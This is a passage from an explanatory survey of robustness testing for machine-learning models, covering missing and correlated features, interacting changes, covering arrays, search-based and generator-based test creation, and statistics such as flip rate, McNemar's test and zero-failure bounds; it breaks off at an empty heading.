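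| UniPredict | 3.8% | 15 | 2 |
| NODE | 3.1% | 22 | 20 |

NODE lost the least accuracy of these six but still ranked near the bottom because it performed poorly to begin with. A small loss is therefore not enough reason to choose a model. Cheng and colleagues found that models that do well on complete data generally also do better when features are missing. ModernNCA was an exception, falling from first place to last.

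They also found that removing features more strongly related to the answer did more damage. The correlation between the loss and the combined relevance of the removed features was 0.74. A tester with little time should therefore start with the features that matter most to the prediction.

Editing less informative columns can also reduce performance. Perciballi, Fall and colleagues (2026), in *Are Tabular Foundation Models Robust to Realistic Query Distribution Shifts*, tested six models that learn a task from labelled example rows supplied with each new case. The models had to detect conditions such as cirrhosis and type 2 diabetes from the shares of different microbes in gut samples. The researchers left the most informative microbes unchanged and either removed common but uninformative ones, turned low readings into zeros, or replaced zeros with readings seen in other samples. All three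 edits reduced performance, and replacing zeros reduced it most.

However, the shares in each sample must add up to 1, so changing one feature means changing at least one other. The researchers therefore had to rescale every row after an edit. This also altered the readings for the informative microbes, which may explain part of the loss.

Gaps can also be scattered across a table instead of affecting whole columns. *Data Language Models* (2026) gives results for XGBoost, a widely used tree model, on 15 datasets with randomly deleted test entries. The score is the probability that the model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5. When column averages filled the gaps, the score fell from 0.924 with no missing entries to 0.642 with 70% missing. This comparison may understate how well XGBoost handles missing data, because XGBoost can process blank entries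 without averages and the paper introduces a rival model.

### Changes that only matter together

The same change can have opposite effects on different records. Goldstein, Kapelner and colleagues (2013), in *Peeking Inside the Black Box*, the paper that introduced ICE curves, show this with 1,000 artificial records generated by the formula

Y = 0.2X₁ − 5X₂ + 10X₂ · 1(X₃ ≥ 0) + noise

The term 1(X₃ ≥ 0) equals 1 when X₃ is zero or more, and 0 otherwise. Raising X₂ by one unit therefore lowers Y by 5 when X₃ is negative and raises it by 5 when it isn't. In the artificial data, X₃ is negative about half the time.

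The team trained a model on these records and made a *partial dependence plot*, which shows the model's average prediction over all records at each value of X₂. The line was nearly flat, as if X₂ didn't matter, because the two effects cancelled out. When they drew an ICE curve for each record, about half the curves rose and the rest fell.

They found a similar pattern in a model of Boston house prices. On average, the age of the homes in a neighborhood made little difference to the predicted price. But predictions tended to rise with age where homes had many rooms and fall where they had few. A feature's ICE curves are parallel if its effect doesn't depend on the other features, so curves that cross or spread apart are a sign that it does.

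Two changes can also be harmless separately and harmful together. Let a be 1 if a loan applicant is self-employed and 0 otherwise, and let b be 1 if the credit score is blank and 0 otherwise. Suppose the bank approves a loan when the following score is at least 0:

s = 1.0 − 0.6a − 0.6b

A salaried applicant with a credit score gets s = 1.0. If the tester changes only the employment type, s falls to 0.4 and the bank still approves the loan. Blanking only the credit score also gives 0.4 and an approval. With both changes, s is −0.2 and the bank refuses.

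A tester who can see the score s could predict this, because two reductions of 0.6 add up to more than 1.0, but an auditor who sees only the decisions could not. Even with the score, adding the separate effects would fail for a model like the one in Goldstein and colleagues' example, where the effect of one feature depends on another.

Starting from varied records helps. If the tester blanked the credit score of someone who was already self-employed, the refusal would appear after a single change. But single changes only uncover combinations one step away from a record in the sample, and only 1% of the bank's past applicants were self-employed. Twenty yes-or-no features allow 20 single changes, 190 pairs and more than a million combinations in total, which is too many to test by hand, so larger searches need automation.

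### Correlated features and forced extrapolation

Changing one feature can also create a case that cannot occur. For example, if a tester changes only the age in a mortgage holder's record, from 45 to 5, the record then describes a five-year-old with a mortgage.

In *Please Stop Permuting Features*, Hooker and Mentch (2019) argue that results from such inputs can be highly misleading. Their main target is permutation importance, which involves shuffling one column among the records and measuring how much the model's errors grow. Shuffling pregnancy status in a medical dataset, for example, produces pregnant men. The model has no training examples near these cases, so it must extrapolate. Its output depends largely on how that type of model behaves away from its data, and may reveal little about how the feature relates to the answer. The same objection applies to ICE curves and to any toggle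 that separates features that normally go together.

They demonstrate the problem with two features, x₁ and x₂, that lie between 0 and 1 and have a correlation of 0.9. The correct answer is x₁ plus a little noise, so x₂ has no effect on it. They train a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. Each tree splits the training examples into groups using tests such as whether x₁ is above 0.6. For a new input, the tree predicts the average answer in the group where the input falls.

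For an input with x₁ = 0.9 and x₂ = 0.9, the forest predicts about 0.9, because the training data contains many similar examples. If we change x₂ to 0.1, the correct answer is still about 0.9, but there are almost no training examples nearby. Some trees group the input with examples where x₁ is high, and predict a high value. Others group it with examples where x₂ is low, and predict a low value because x₁ is also low in those examples. The average prediction falls, so x₂ appears to matter.

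Neural networks made less predictable errors. Hooker and Mentch trained 100 of them on this kind of data and found that predictions differed much more between networks in regions without examples. The result of an unrealistic toggle may therefore depend partly on which of several equally accurate networks the developer deployed.

In a larger simulation with ten features, both types of model ranked two correlated features above three others that had the same influence on the answer. A linear model ranked them correctly because it extends the same straight line beyond its data. The problem therefore requires both correlated features and a flexible model, a combination that Hooker and Mentch consider very common.

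Testers can avoid the most unrealistic inputs by choosing new values that fit the rest of the record. Hooker and Mentch suggest limiting each ICE curve to the range that is plausible given the other features. In *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026) propose several more elaborate methods for avoiding impossible data, such as records of retired children. In one, they predict a feature from all the others and shuffle only the part that the prediction leaves unexplained. They do this on a transformed scale that keeps every new value within the range of the real data. They prove that the new records follow the same distribution as the originals, but the proof assumes a particular kind of dependence between features, which real data may not have. Hooker and Mentch also recommend retraining the model without the feature, which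 can show how useful the feature is, but the retrained model is not the one in use.

Changing correlated features separately can also make a model look more stable than it is. Prakash and colleagues used credit-card records from Taiwan, which include six months of closely related bills, to compare noise that moved correlated columns together with noise that moved each column independently. With equally strong noise in every part of the data, the independent changes moved the predictions of three models 10% to 15% less, partly because changes to different bills often offset one another.

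### When impossible inputs are real

Hooker and Mentch's argument is strongest against people who want to learn how a feature relates to the answer. Someone testing a deployed model instead wants to know what the model would do. The forest's low prediction is a mistake, but the forest would produce it if given that input, and the bank would act on it.

Impossible-looking inputs reach live systems through data errors. If a clerk types 2021 instead of 1981 as the year of birth, a 45-year-old homeowner with a mortgage is recorded as five years old. The model should then treat the applicant as a 45-year-old, or the bank's software should ask someone to check the date.

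The tester must say what the edit simulates. Suppose an edit changes an applicant's age from 45 to 25. If it simulates a typing error, every other column should stay the same, and so should the correct decision. If it represents the younger customers the bank expects at its new branch, their incomes, debts and years in the job will differ too, and the correct decision may change with them.

*Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) measures what can happen when someone assumes the wrong cause for a change in the data. Its example is a model that predicts which users of a music streaming service will cancel. Recorded activity may drop because people are listening less, which makes them more likely to cancel. It may also drop because the software fails to match users with their listening records and fills in zeros, in which case the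 users are as active as before and no more likely to cancel.

The researchers simulated a drop in listening and a fault that set activity to zero for a random half of the users, both separately and together. They then estimated the model's performance on the new data without using the new outcomes, and compared the estimates with its actual performance. One method, importance weighting, gives more weight to past users who resemble the current ones, which makes sense if the users have changed. The other, optimal transport, pairs current records with past ones and keeps the past outcomes, which makes sense if only the recorded data have changed. The table shows the average error in the estimated F1 score, a measure of accuracy that runs from 0 to 1.

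| What changed | Assume no change | Importance weighting | Optimal transport |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users listened less | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| Activity wrongly set to zero | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Each method worked well when its assumption was right, but when the assumption was wrong or both changes happened together, the estimate was worse than assuming that performance hadn't changed. The activity figures alone aren't enough to identify the cause, so Leest and colleagues look for evidence in the data pipeline, such as a record of which users the software failed to match.

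## How are changes and combinations of changes found automatically?

Suppose the bank's loan model uses ten features, and a tester picks two alternative values for each. The tester can then change one feature in 20 ways, two features in 180 ways (45 pairs, with four ways to change each), and three features in 960 ways (120 groups, with eight ways to change each). Each feature has three possible values, including the original, so there are 3¹⁰ = 59,049 settings in total. At one second per run, testing them all on a single application would take more than 16 hours. Automated methods run only a small share of the settings, and they differ mainly in how they choose which ones to run.

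### Covering every pair or triple

*Combinatorial testing* uses each test to try many pairs of values at once. A set of tests that includes every combination of values for every pair of features is called a pairwise *covering array*. The table shows one for three yes-or-no features of a loan application.

| Test | Self-employed | Credit score blank | Debts above $20,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | No | No |
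| 2 | No | Yes | Yes |
| 3 | Yes | No | Yes |
| 4 | Yes | Yes | No |

Any two columns contain all four combinations of yes and no, so four tests cover every pair, while testing every combination of all three changes would take eight. Test 4 would catch the model described earlier, which rejects applicants who are self-employed and have a blank credit score but not applicants with only one of these changes. However, no test has "yes" in all three columns, so these tests would miss a failure that occurs only when all three changes are made together.

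The reduction in tests grows with the number of features. For ten features with two values each, LogiGear Magazine shows an array of 13 tests that covers every combination of values for any three features, whereas testing all combinations of the ten would take 1,024 tests. The bank's features have three values each, counting the original, so any two of them have nine combinations, and a pairwise array needs at least nine tests and in practice a few more. Free software for building such arrays comes with a tutorial by Kuhn, Kacker and Lei (2010). Testers can also set rules that exclude impossible combinations. In one small example in *An Extensive Empirical Study on Evaluation Metrics for Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2026), such rules remove two of 36 possible tests.

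The main argument for testing combinations of at most two or three changes comes from ordinary software. LogiGear Magazine's *combinatorial software testing* discusses a web server in which a single value caused about 40% of the failures, two values together caused another 30%, and three or fewer caused almost 90% in total. Faulty code usually fails whenever its conditions are met, so one test of the right pair exposes the fault. But a trained model may fail on a pair of changes applied to one photo and handle the same pair correctly on another, so testing each pair once can miss failures.

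Wan and Wang (2026), in *M3-Test*, measured how much combining changes matters for models that answer questions about photos. They took 1,500 questions and applied five kinds of change to the photo, such as blur, and five to the wording, such as typos, each at four strengths. This gave each question 40 tests with one change and 400 that changed both the photo and the wording. They ran all the tests on four open models with 2.7 to 8 billion parameters. In one case, a model correctly answered "Black" when the photo was slightly blurred, and again when some letters in the question were replaced by lookalikes, but it answered "Brown" when both changes were made.

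For the two strongest models, both from the Qwen family, Wan and Wang looked at the questions that had passed every test with a single change. Fewer than 0.6% of the combined tests on these questions failed, but 26% to 29% of the questions failed at least one. Those questions failed about seven of their 400 combined tests on average. With 400 tests per question, some of this was to be expected. But if the failures had been spread evenly, only about 4% or 5% of the questions would have failed more than once, and 20% to 22% did. When the researchers reran the failed tests, about 90% failed again.

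Because Wan and Wang had run every combination, they could also check how many of the vulnerable questions a smaller set of tests would have found. With 25 combined tests per question, pairwise covering arrays found 53% to 57%. Testing the strongest changes first found 65% to 68%, probably because a covering array includes weak changes as often as strong ones. Starting with the combinations that had most often caused failures in other models found about 80%, nearly as many as an order based on the same model's failures on other photos. A company that has already tested earlier models in full can reuse those results with little extra work, but collecting them from scratch would take more than 300,000 model calls.

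### Predicting three changes from two

A covering array gives results only for the combinations it contains. Arif, Botoeva and Hartung (2026), in *TESTIFAI*, try to estimate the rest. Their program, TestifAI, works as follows:

1. The tester chooses the perturbations and their severity levels. With brightness, zoom and motion blur, each at a level from 0 (unchanged) to 5, there are 6³ = 216 settings.
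2. The program runs the model with no change, with each of the 15 single changes and with each of the 75 pairs. It applies each setting to a whole set of labelled inputs, in batches of 100, and can stop early once the results settle.
3. It trains an auxiliary model, a random forest, on the outcomes. The forest learns to predict from the severity levels whether the tested model will be right.
4. The forest predicts the results for the 125 triples, which the program never runs.
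5. The tester can then ask for the average accuracy over any group of settings, such as all those with zoom above level 2.

The score for a setting σ is the share of inputs that the model still gets right:

r(σ) = (1/N) Σᵢ 1[M(π_σ(xᵢ)) = yᵢ]

Here M is the model, N is the number of inputs, yᵢ is the correct answer for input xᵢ, and π_σ applies the changes. The term in brackets is 1 when the model is right and 0 when it is wrong.

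If the changes acted independently, a tester could predict a model's score on a pair of changes without the forest, by multiplying its scores on each change alone. A model that scores 0.9 with one change and 0.8 with another would score 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 with both. Arif and colleagues describe a statistical test for whether this rule fits the pairs. The rule also requires a model that is almost always right on unchanged inputs. If a model is right on 82% of unchanged inputs and two changes don't lower its accuracy, it scores 0.82 with either or both, but multiplying predicts 0.67 for the pair.

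Arif and colleagues evaluated the forest on five tasks: reading handwritten digits, classifying small photos, detecting objects in driving scenes, recognizing German traffic signs, and judging whether two questions from the website Quora mean the same thing. They also ran every combination to compare the predictions with the real scores. They report an aggregate error of less than 7% and 60% to 80% fewer model calls. Leaving out combinations of three changes cut model calls by 58% on every task. Stopping early raised the reduction to between 62% and 83% on four tasks but made no difference on the Quora questions. With four perturbations there are 1,296 settings, and only 171 involve two changes or fewer, so running only those would cut model calls by about 87% even without stopping early.

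The predictions were least accurate where a tester most needs them, for settings with all three changes at level 3 or higher. The error there reached 0.109, or about 11 percentage points. Of the groups into which the team divided the settings to measure error, this was the only one that contained no settings from the forest's training data. A random forest averages outcomes from its training data, so it can't predict a lower accuracy for a triple than the lowest measured for a single change or a pair. Three severe changes together may well reduce accuracy further. Arif and colleagues found that adding some triples to the training data improved the predictions, and they recommend this when a tester suspects that three changes interact.

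TestifAI also predicts averages over many inputs. In Wan and Wang's experiment, the overall failure rate was below 0.6%, yet more than a quarter of the questions failed at least once, so a high predicted average is weak evidence about any particular input.

Combining several changes can make an input unrecognizable, so the team checks for this with automatic scores. For images they use Kernel Inception Distance (KID), which measures how much a set of altered images differs from the originals, and for text they use BERTScore, which compares meanings. They train a second forest on the scores for single changes and pairs to predict the scores for larger combinations, so a tester can leave out settings with poor predicted quality.

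These scores can reduce the number of settings to inspect, but they are too rough to replace the validity checks described earlier. In one task, images with a KID up to about 0.06 generally looked valid to the team, but the average prediction error was about 0.1 on two of the five tasks, which would make such a cut-off useless. The researchers also found pairs of images with equal scores in which only one image was recognizable.

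### Searching for failures

A tester who mainly wants to find failures can focus on the kinds of input where they occur. *Search-based testing* scores each test by how close the system came to failing, then builds new tests from those that came closest. *STELLAR* (Sorokin, Vasilev and colleagues, 2026) applied this to language-model applications, including a BMW assistant that recommends restaurants, garages and other places to drivers.

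The program STELLAR describes each request to the assistant by 13 features of three kinds. Content features include the type of place, the cuisine and the minimum rating. Style features include politeness and slang. Perturbation features include missing words, fillers such as "hm", and words replaced by others that sound the same, which imitate errors in speech recognition. The features allow about 11.7 million combinations, and testing them all at five seconds each would take nearly two years.

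The program starts with 20 random combinations of features and removes features that clash, such as a cuisine for a hospital. A language model, GPT-4o mini, then turns each combination into a request of up to 12 words. For example, if the combination calls for a polite request for an Italian bar with a rating of 4, it might write "Could you find me please an Italian bar, rated 4".

Once the assistant has replied, two *fitness functions* score the reply from 0 to 1, with low scores for bad replies. For the first, GPT-4o mini acts as a judge and rates how relevant the reply is (R), how direct it is (D) and whether it offers a next step (P). The program combines the three ratings:

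f₁ = 0.55R + 0.30D + 0.15P

The second score, f₂, measures how well the recommended place matches the request, with the type of place counting double. The test counts as a failure if either score is below 0.75.

The program then favors the combinations with the lowest scores and uses them to make new ones. It may swap features between two of them, so that an Italian restaurant and a German bar become a German restaurant and an Italian bar. It may also replace a feature at random, for instance by turning the restaurant into a bakery. It discards requests nearly identical to earlier ones and repeats the cycle for three hours.

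Sorokin and colleagues tested BMW's assistant and a similar one they built from public data, comparing STELLAR with random selection and with a combinatorial method based on sets of four features. On average, STELLAR's tests failed 2.5 times as often. In a separate experiment, they used the same methods and ASTRAL, an earlier tool that works through a grid of topics and styles, to look for unsafe answers from six language models. STELLAR's tests failed on average 2.2 times as often as those of the best alternative.

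A search that keeps returning to what caused failures before can miss other kinds of failure, even if it finds more failures overall. When the researchers grouped similar failures, the ones STELLAR found covered 99% of the groups for BMW's assistant, compared with 95% and 96% for the other methods. But in the search for unsafe answers from DeepSeek-V2, a relatively weak model, STELLAR covered only 79% of the groups, while random selection covered 89%.

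The automatic judge is another reason for caution, because its mistakes may explain part of STELLAR's advantage. Ten BMW employees rated 30 replies, and GPT-4o mini's verdicts matched the majority view with an F1 score of only 0.71. STELLAR looks for replies with low scores, so it will tend to find more replies that the judge marks down by mistake than random selection does. The scoring is also strict about style. A fully relevant reply that got zero for directness could score at most 0.70 on f₁, so it would count as a failure even if it sent the driver to the right restaurant.

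Still, some of the failures were useful to find. The researchers sorted the BMW assistant's failures into nine types, and an experienced tester of such systems considered all nine realistic. Two had not come up in earlier testing. In one, an altered request led the assistant to misread a place name, and in the other, the assistant gave the driver technical instructions meant for the software. Another type involved switching languages. When asked "Schau me please a bar", the assistant replied in German that it had found nothing suitable.

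### Editing one feature inside an image generator

To find out whether an image classifier relies on eyebrows, a tester has to change the eyebrows in a portrait and leave the rest of the face alone. This is harder than blurring or darkening the portrait, because a photo, unlike a table, has no separate column for each feature. *Feature-Aware Test Generation for Deep Learning Models* (Chen, Weissl and Stocco, 2026) describes a program called Detect that makes such edits inside an image generator.

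The generator, StyleGAN, turns random numbers into a realistic image. Along the way it computes 9,088 values, called channels, many of which control one visible attribute, such as lighting or the shape of the eyebrows. Detect generates a face, passes it to a classifier that decides whether the person is wearing glasses, and estimates how sensitive the classifier's score is to each channel:

α_c = ∂F(G(s)) / ∂s_c

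Here s is the list of channel values, G is the generator, F is the classifier's score and s_c is the value of channel c. The derivative α_c measures how quickly the score changes as s_c changes.

Detect then alters the most sensitive channels one at a time, in the direction that should make the classifier less confident, and generates a new image for each. If the classifier's score drops by more than 40%, a vision-language model compares the new image with the original to check whether the glasses have changed. If they haven't, Detect records that the classifier relies on an irrelevant feature. Otherwise, Detect adjusts the edit until it finds a point where the classifier's decision flips, and the vision-language model labels the resulting image.

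Chen and colleagues used Detect to compare two classifiers that were almost equally accurate at spotting glasses. One, based on the ResNet50 network, was right on 99.70% of test images, and the other, SWAG, on 99.17%. Of the edits that strongly affected ResNet50, 21% changed something other than the glasses, compared with 67% for SWAG. ResNet50 responded to details such as eyebrow height and clothing, while SWAG responded to broader features such as lighting and face width.

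Those percentages probably overstate the contrast. They exclude channels that affected only one image, which removed two-thirds of the influential edits for SWAG but only a quarter for ResNet50. In absolute numbers, SWAG had 113 influential edits to irrelevant features and ResNet50 had 86. A 40% drop in the score also doesn't necessarily change the classifier's answer. StyleGAN's channels are not perfectly separate, so an edit to the eyebrows may also slightly alter the glasses.

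Detect was much faster than Mimicry, an earlier tool that blends whole images. Detect took about 1.3 seconds to produce a test image near the point where the glasses classifier's prediction changed, compared with 97 seconds for Mimicry, and it altered the image less. In car detection, however, Mimicry's images came closer to the point where the prediction changed. Chen and colleagues also retrained the last layer of ResNet50 on a mix of ordinary and generated images. Its accuracy on held-out generated images rose from 93.5% to 100%, and its accuracy on ordinary images stayed the same. The generated images used for retraining and testing came from the same generator, so the improvement may not extend to unusual real photos.

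Testers have used the internal activity of neural networks to design tests since at least 2017, when DeepXplore introduced *neuron coverage*, the share of a network's internal units that a set of tests activates. DeepTest applied the idea to driverless cars by altering road images with changes such as blur, rain and fog. Testers hoped that activating more units would expose more faults, much as running more lines of code does in ordinary software. But Arif and colleagues note that later work found higher coverage doesn't necessarily expose more errors, and that pursuing it often produces unnatural inputs. TestifAI still uses DeepTest's image changes in its driving task.

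### Choosing a method

The methods make different demands on the tester and cover different parts of the possible inputs.

| Method | Access needed | Main cost | Realism | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covering array | Outputs | A few dozen runs per input | Depends on the tester's values and rules | Every pair or triple of chosen values |
| TestifAI | Outputs, plus correct answers | Every single change and pair, on a whole test set | Automatic scores give a rough guide | An estimated average for every combination |
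| STELLAR | Outputs | Hours of calls to the system, a writer and a judge | Reviewers judged 93.5% of 50 sample requests valid | Mostly areas where failures are common |
| Detect | The model's internals, plus a suitable image generator | A few seconds per image, after training the generator | Realistic images, with some side effects | One feature at a time |

An outside auditor usually cannot use Detect's fast version, because calculating the derivatives requires access to the classifier's internals. Detect can instead change each of the 9,088 channels slightly and measure the effect on the classifier's output. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, this slower version took 140 seconds per image, compared with 6 for the fast version. Changing the channels it selected also lowered the classifier's score by about a tenth as much as changing those the fast version selected.

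For a tabular model such as the bank's, a covering array is a sensible first step because it needs relatively few tests and shows exactly which pairs of values the tester has tried. The tester should run it on many different applications, since Wan and Wang's results suggest that a combination can be harmless for one input and harmful for another. A search makes more sense when there are too many combinations to cover, as with the requests to BMW's assistant, and when a program can score the answers reliably.

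Three of the four methods vary only the features that somebody has listed. If nobody lists how long an applicant has lived at their address, no covering array or search will vary it. Detect takes its features from the image generator, which is how it could find that a classifier for glasses responded to eyebrows. But a generator trained on ordinary portraits may never produce the unusual faces that the classifier will receive in use.

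### Why a search can't show how common failures are

When STELLAR tested the navigation assistants, 24% of its tests failed with GPT-5-Chat as the underlying model and 39% failed with Mistral 7B. STELLAR was searching for requests that would fail, so these percentages don't measure how often a driver's requests would fail. A better search would have produced a higher percentage from the same assistant.

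Ray and Thakkar (2026), in *How Often Does Your Program Fail?*, illustrate the problem with a warning system that alerts pilots when an aircraft is too close to the ground. Suppose a tester finds a combination of altitude, descent rate and terrain for which the alarm sounds too late. The fault is real, but a regulator also needs to know how often aircraft meet those conditions. The failure rate is

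p = Σₓ D(x) · fail(x)

where D(x) is the probability of input x in actual use, and fail(x) is 1 if the system fails on x and 0 otherwise. A search finds inputs for which fail(x) is 1, but it provides no information about D(x).

Suppose a search finds that the loan model's only fault is wrongly refusing self-employed applicants with a blank credit score. If one applicant in 5,000 is in this group, the fault affects at most 0.02% of applicants. At the new branch, 30% of applicants are self-employed. If 5% of those have a blank credit score, the fault could affect 1.5% of applicants there, which is 75 times the share. The search would find the same failures in both cases.

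A search that finds nothing doesn't put a limit on the failure rate either, because it may have looked in the wrong places. Random tests do, provided that the tester draws them from the inputs the system meets in use. If the failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n random tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives roughly

p ≈ 3/n

If a bank tests its model on 3,000 randomly chosen applications and finds no failures, it can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 0.1%. The bank still needs some way to recognize a failure. The method is impractical for very rare failures. Ray and Thakkar calculate that showing a rate below one in a billion would take about three billion tests without a failure.

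Proving mathematically that most inputs are safe reduces the number of tests needed, because testers can then sample only from the rest. If the unproven inputs make up a thousandth of actual use, three million tests are enough. This works for some conventional programs, but it is usually impossible to prove that a large neural network behaves correctly on nearly all its inputs.

A more practical option for the bank is to divide applicants into groups, test a random sample from each, and weight the results:

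p = Σₖ wₖpₖ

Here wₖ is the share of applicants in group k and pₖ is their failure rate. The bank can take extra samples from small groups where a search has found problems, because the weights prevent those groups from distorting the total. Each sample has to be random, so the failures that the search found can't be used to estimate pₖ. The weights also have to match current use. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) notes that developers often already have a collection of tests, but that these don't follow the distribution of conditions in which the system will operate.

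Developers of driverless cars have to divide their effort between testing chosen scenarios, such as a pedestrian stepping out from behind a bus, and driving many miles in whatever conditions arise. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (2025) compares how safe a car would be after each kind of testing, assuming that engineers fix the faults they find, and concludes that neither is always better. Scenarios can expose a rare fault quickly if the developers have thought of the right situation. Random driving can expose faults that nobody thought of, but it may take a very long time to reach a rare one.

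## How are the results measured, and when does a model pass?

Suppose the bank takes 1,000 old loan applications whose outcomes it knows, adds the kind of clerical errors its staff make to a copy of each, and runs the model on both versions. None of the errors should change the right decision. The model is right about 900 of the original applications and 880 of the edited ones, so the *accuracy drop* is 2 percentage points. The table shows what happened to the individual applications.

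| | Right after the edit | Wrong after the edit | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right before the edit | 850 | 50 | 900 |
| Wrong before the edit | 30 | 70 | 100 |
| Total | 880 | 120 | 1,000 |

The edits turned 50 right decisions into wrong ones and 30 wrong decisions into right ones. The 2-point drop hides these 80 changes because most of them cancel out. The *flip rate* counts them all:

flip rate = (1/N) Σᵢ 1[f(T(xᵢ)) ≠ f(xᵢ)] = 80/1,000 = 8%

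As before, f is the model and T(xᵢ) is the edited version of input xᵢ. If a task has more than two possible answers, the model can also switch from one wrong answer to another, so the flip rate may be higher than the share of inputs whose correctness changed.

The bank can calculate the flip rate without knowing the correct answers, so it can do this for this month's applicants, years before it learns who repaid. It should still check accuracy where it can, since a model that gives everyone the same answer has a flip rate of zero even if many of those answers are wrong.

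### Could the drop be chance?

Another 1,000 loans might have shown no drop. *McNemar's test*, a standard test for paired results, considers only the cases in which correctness changed. If the edits did no harm on balance, each of the 80 changes would be equally likely to go either way, like the toss of a coin. With b changes from right to wrong and c from wrong to right, the statistic is

χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c) = (50 − 30)² / 80 = 5.0

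If the edits did no harm on balance, a statistic this large would come up about 2.5% of the time (p ≈ 0.025). That is fair evidence of a real drop, but its size is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.25 to 3.75 points.

A tester who ignored the pairing and treated the two scores as coming from separate sets of 1,000 loans would get a p-value of about 0.15 and might dismiss the drop.

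The same 2-point drop can be strong or weak evidence. If 20 decisions became wrong and none became right, McNemar's statistic would be 20, which is very unlikely to be chance. If 120 became wrong and 100 became right, it would be 1.8 (p ≈ 0.18). If 40 decisions changed in each direction, it would be zero even though the typing errors had reversed 80 decisions, so McNemar's test can't replace the flip rate.

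The test also assumes that the pairs are independent, which is false when a tester makes many versions of each original. Golsefid's 4,473 edited questions, for example, all come from 100 mathematics problems, and a model that misunderstands one problem may fail on dozens of its versions. A common remedy is to draw 100 problems at random from the 100, allowing repeats, and recalculate the drop using every version of the problems drawn. After a few thousand repetitions, the spread of the results measures how uncertain the drop is.

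### Average and worst-case accuracy

*Worst-case accuracy* is like Gardner and colleagues' contrast consistency, but for edits that leave the correct answer the same. An input counts only if the model gets every version of it right:

worst-case accuracy = (1/N) Σᵢ min_T 1[f(T(xᵢ)) = yᵢ]

where yᵢ is the correct answer and the minimum is over all the edits T that the tester tried. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, use a measure of this kind on unedited video. They take a frame and its neighbors, up to ten on either side, and count the model as right only if it is right on all of them.

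Worst-case accuracy can be far below the average. Suppose a model is right on 95% of inputs under each of ten edits. If it fails on the same 5% of inputs every time, its worst-case accuracy is also 95%. If its failures are independent across edits, the figure is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, and if it never fails on the same input under two edits, the figure is 50%. Adding edits can lower the figure but never raise it, so two worst-case scores are comparable only if the testers tried the same edits.

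### Severity curves

A tester who uses only one severity may choose one at which every model does well or every model fails. Plotting accuracy at several severities gives a *severity curve*. The table shows made-up curves for two models, where level 0 means unedited inputs.

| Severity level | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90% | 88% | 86% | 84% | 60% | 32% |
| Model B | 80% | 78% | 74% | 70% | 66% | 62% |

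Both models average 70% over levels 1 to 5. The bank should prefer model A if most real errors are mild and model B if severe errors are common.

Golsefid reduces each curve to a *collapse point*, the first level at which accuracy falls below 80% of the model's own baseline:

CP = min{k : acc(L_k) < 0.8 × acc(L₀)}

Model A's threshold is 72%, so it collapses at level 4. Model B's is 64%, so it collapses at level 5. The relative threshold makes it possible to compare strong and weak models, but it requires less accuracy from the weak one. An accuracy of 66% counts as a collapse for model A but not for model B. Model A also collapses first even though it is more accurate at every level up to 3.

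Chance affects the collapse point too. Golsefid's seven types of edit have five levels each, so each level has about 128 questions on average. If a model with a baseline of 90% has a true accuracy of 76% at some level, it will score below 72% on 128 questions roughly one time in six, and the tester will then record a collapse that didn't happen.

Golsefid's other summary, *stability*, is an average that gives more weight to larger edits:

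stability = Σᵢ cᵢsᵢ / Σᵢ sᵢ

Here cᵢ is 1 if the model answers test i correctly and 0 if it doesn't, and sᵢ is the share of the text that the edit changed. Suppose a model is tested on two edits with s = 0.1 and two with s = 0.4. Its accuracy is 50% whether it passes only the two small edits or only the two large ones, but its stability is 20% in the first case and 80% in the second.

A program measures the share of changed text, s, by comparing the characters in the two versions. Golsefid also uses this share to set the severity level of most edits, because a language model asked for a level-3 edit may produce a level-2 one. This makes the levels reproducible, but the share of characters changed is a poor guide to difficulty. Adding 400 characters of harmless background to a 200-character problem gives s = 0.5, while changing one letter gives s = 0.005, even if the change turns "now" into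 "not".

### Models whose answers vary

Language models often give different answers to the same question, so some flips have nothing to do with the edit. If a model has a 90% chance of answering a question correctly on each run, two runs on the unedited question will differ in correctness 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 18% of the time. A flip rate of 20% after an edit would then be mostly noise. A tester can measure this background rate by running the original questions twice and counting the flips.

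Running each version several times and averaging the results reduces the noise, but it doesn't make up for having few inputs. With n inputs and k runs of each, the variance of the average score is

variance = B/n + W/(nk)

where B measures how much the inputs differ in difficulty and W measures how much the model varies on the same input. Suppose B is 0.12 and W is 0.04. With 100 inputs run once each, the standard error is 4.0 percentage points. Running each input ten times lowers it to 3.5 points. Spending the same 1,000 runs on 1,000 different inputs lowers it to 1.3.

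Testers often rerun only the failures, as Cho and colleagues did, and also Wan and Wang. This is a good way to check whether a failure is repeatable. But if the tester deletes every failure that passes the second time, the failure rate will be too low, because some of the original passes would also have changed to failures on a second run.

How to combine the runs depends on how people use the model. A customer who asks once cares about the average, but if a thousand customers ask the same question, a rare bad answer will reach somebody. A model that fails on 2% of runs has an 18% chance of failing at least once in ten runs.

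### What zero failures can establish

A tester who sees no failures in 300 trials can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 1%, because the upper limit after n trials without a failure is about 3/n. This limit applies only to the population from which the tester drew the trials. Testing 300 randomly chosen applications with a misspelled employer gives a limit for misspelled employers on similar applications, while running one application 300 times gives a limit for that application alone.

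One failure in 300 trials raises the upper limit on the failure rate to about 1.6%. With one failure, the tester would need 473 trials to show a rate below 1%.

Small tests of this kind also reject good models. A model with a true failure rate of 0.5% is well within a 1% limit but has only a 22% chance of getting through 300 trials without a failure. With 2,000 trials, the tester can allow up to 12 failures and still be 95% confident that the rate is below 1%. The same model would then pass about 79% of the time.

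### Effective robustness

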